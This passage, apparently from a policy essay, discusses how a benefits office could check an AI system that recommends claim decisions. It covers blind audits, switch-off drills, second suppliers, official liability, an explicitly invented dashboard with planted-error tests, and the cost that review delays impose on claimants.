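The same ten people could do the random audits, as long as they decided each claim before seeing the AI's answer. A single disagreement wouldn't prove the AI was wrong, since the office's caseworkers used to disagree with one another one time in six. Two of them could decide some claims separately, and the office could investigate those where both differed from the AI. The audit would become a formality if managers chose only easy claims, or if caseworkers got into trouble for disagreeing with the AI too often.

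Switching the AI off for a day would test whether the office could cope without it. Many hospitals run similar drills, working on paper in case their computers fail. The ten caseworkers would decide 100 claims, and the other 500 would wait until the system came back. The drill might be most useful for showing whether payments to existing claimants also stopped. If ordinary payment software could keep paying them, a minister could turn off the AI without leaving 200,000 people short of money. A drill that managers announced months ahead and staffed with temporary workers would show much less.

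Buying from several suppliers protects against one company's demands or failures. OMB tells agencies only to "consider" contract terms that prevent lock-in. A second supplier means another contract to manage and another system to test, and it adds little protection against shared mistakes if both companies build on the same model. The office could send 5% of its claims to both systems and have people review those where the decisions differ. This would keep the second system ready, but replacing one AI system with another wouldn't help an office that wanted to return decisions to people.

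Making one official personally liable for each system would give that official a reason to pay for these measures. British banking has a similar rule. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, a banking regulator, fined TSB bank's former chief information officer £81,620 for failings in his oversight of a supplier before a disastrous computer upgrade in 2018. The OMB memo requires a signature but sets no penalty for the person who signs. Liability could make officials refuse useful AI, and it would be unfair to someone who had no power to stop the system. An official who signs for fifty systems may also know little about each one.

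### A reassuring dashboard

Offices would need to measure whether these safeguards work. Suppose the benefits office, at the stage when caseworkers still approved each recommendation, had published these invented figures:

| Measure | Result | Innocent explanation | Worrying explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations overruled | 1% | The AI is seldom wrong | Staff approve almost everything |
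| Typical time per review | 12 minutes | Most files are simple | Staff leave files open while doing other work |
| Appeals that succeed | 8% | Most refusals are right | Appeals staff rely on the AI's summaries |
| Time to restore manual work | 18 months | None | None |
| Planted errors caught | Not measured | | |

The first three results could come from an excellent system with careful reviewers or from a poor one that nobody is really checking. Suppose the AI is wrong in 1.1% of cases and reviewers catch 90% of its mistakes. They will overrule about 1% of its recommendations, and about 165 wrong decisions a year will get through. If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases and reviewers catch only a tenth of the mistakes, they will also overrule 1%, but 13,500 wrong decisions a year will get through.

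The missing measure would tell them apart. If the office slipped 200 copied files with known errors into the queue, careful reviewers would catch about 180 of them and inattentive ones about 20. It could then estimate how often the AI was wrong:

AI's error rate ≈ share of recommendations overruled ÷ share of planted errors caught

This works only if reviewers rarely overrule correct recommendations and the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. Reviewers may learn to recognize the planted ones, so the office should compare the estimate with the results of its random audits.

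The time needed to restore manual work measures how locked in an office is to its AI. A minister who wanted people to decide claims again would have to wait 18 months, even if the AI were excellent and the office fully understood its decisions.

### People who wait

All these safeguards take staff or time, and Niu accepts that checking and dissent slow the work down. Delay also harms people. Someone waiting for a disability payment may fall behind on rent, and people breathed dirtier air for the three years it took to change the soot limit.

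Suppose the benefits office held every claim for two weeks so that a caseworker could review it properly. Its 150,000 claimants would wait a combined 300,000 weeks a year. If the AI were wrong in 10% of cases and reviewers caught 90% of the mistakes, that would be about 22 weeks of waiting for each mistake corrected. With an error rate of 1.1%, it would be about 200 weeks. The delay could be sensible if the AI is often wrong but cruel if it rarely is, so an office has to know its error rate before it can decide how long to hold claims.

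Courts have the same problem. If a court receives 1,000 cases a year and decides 900, after ten years 1,000 people are waiting and a new case takes more than a year to reach a judge. An AI tool that helped judges decide 12% more cases would stop the queue from growing. A ban on the tool would protect the judges' independence, but waits would keep getting longer, and few of the people waiting would blame the ban.

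The office could reduce the harm by paying approved claims at once and holding only the refusals, much as Medicare's trial requires a clinician to confirm a refusal but not an approval. If it refused 30% of claims, this would cut the total wait from 300,000 weeks to 90,000, though some people would receive money they weren't entitled to. The office can do random audits after it has paid, and a one-day rehearsal delays most of that day's claims only until the next morning. If delay is a concern, the office could start with audits and rehearsals and use long pauses only for the kinds of claim where its audits find the most mistakes.
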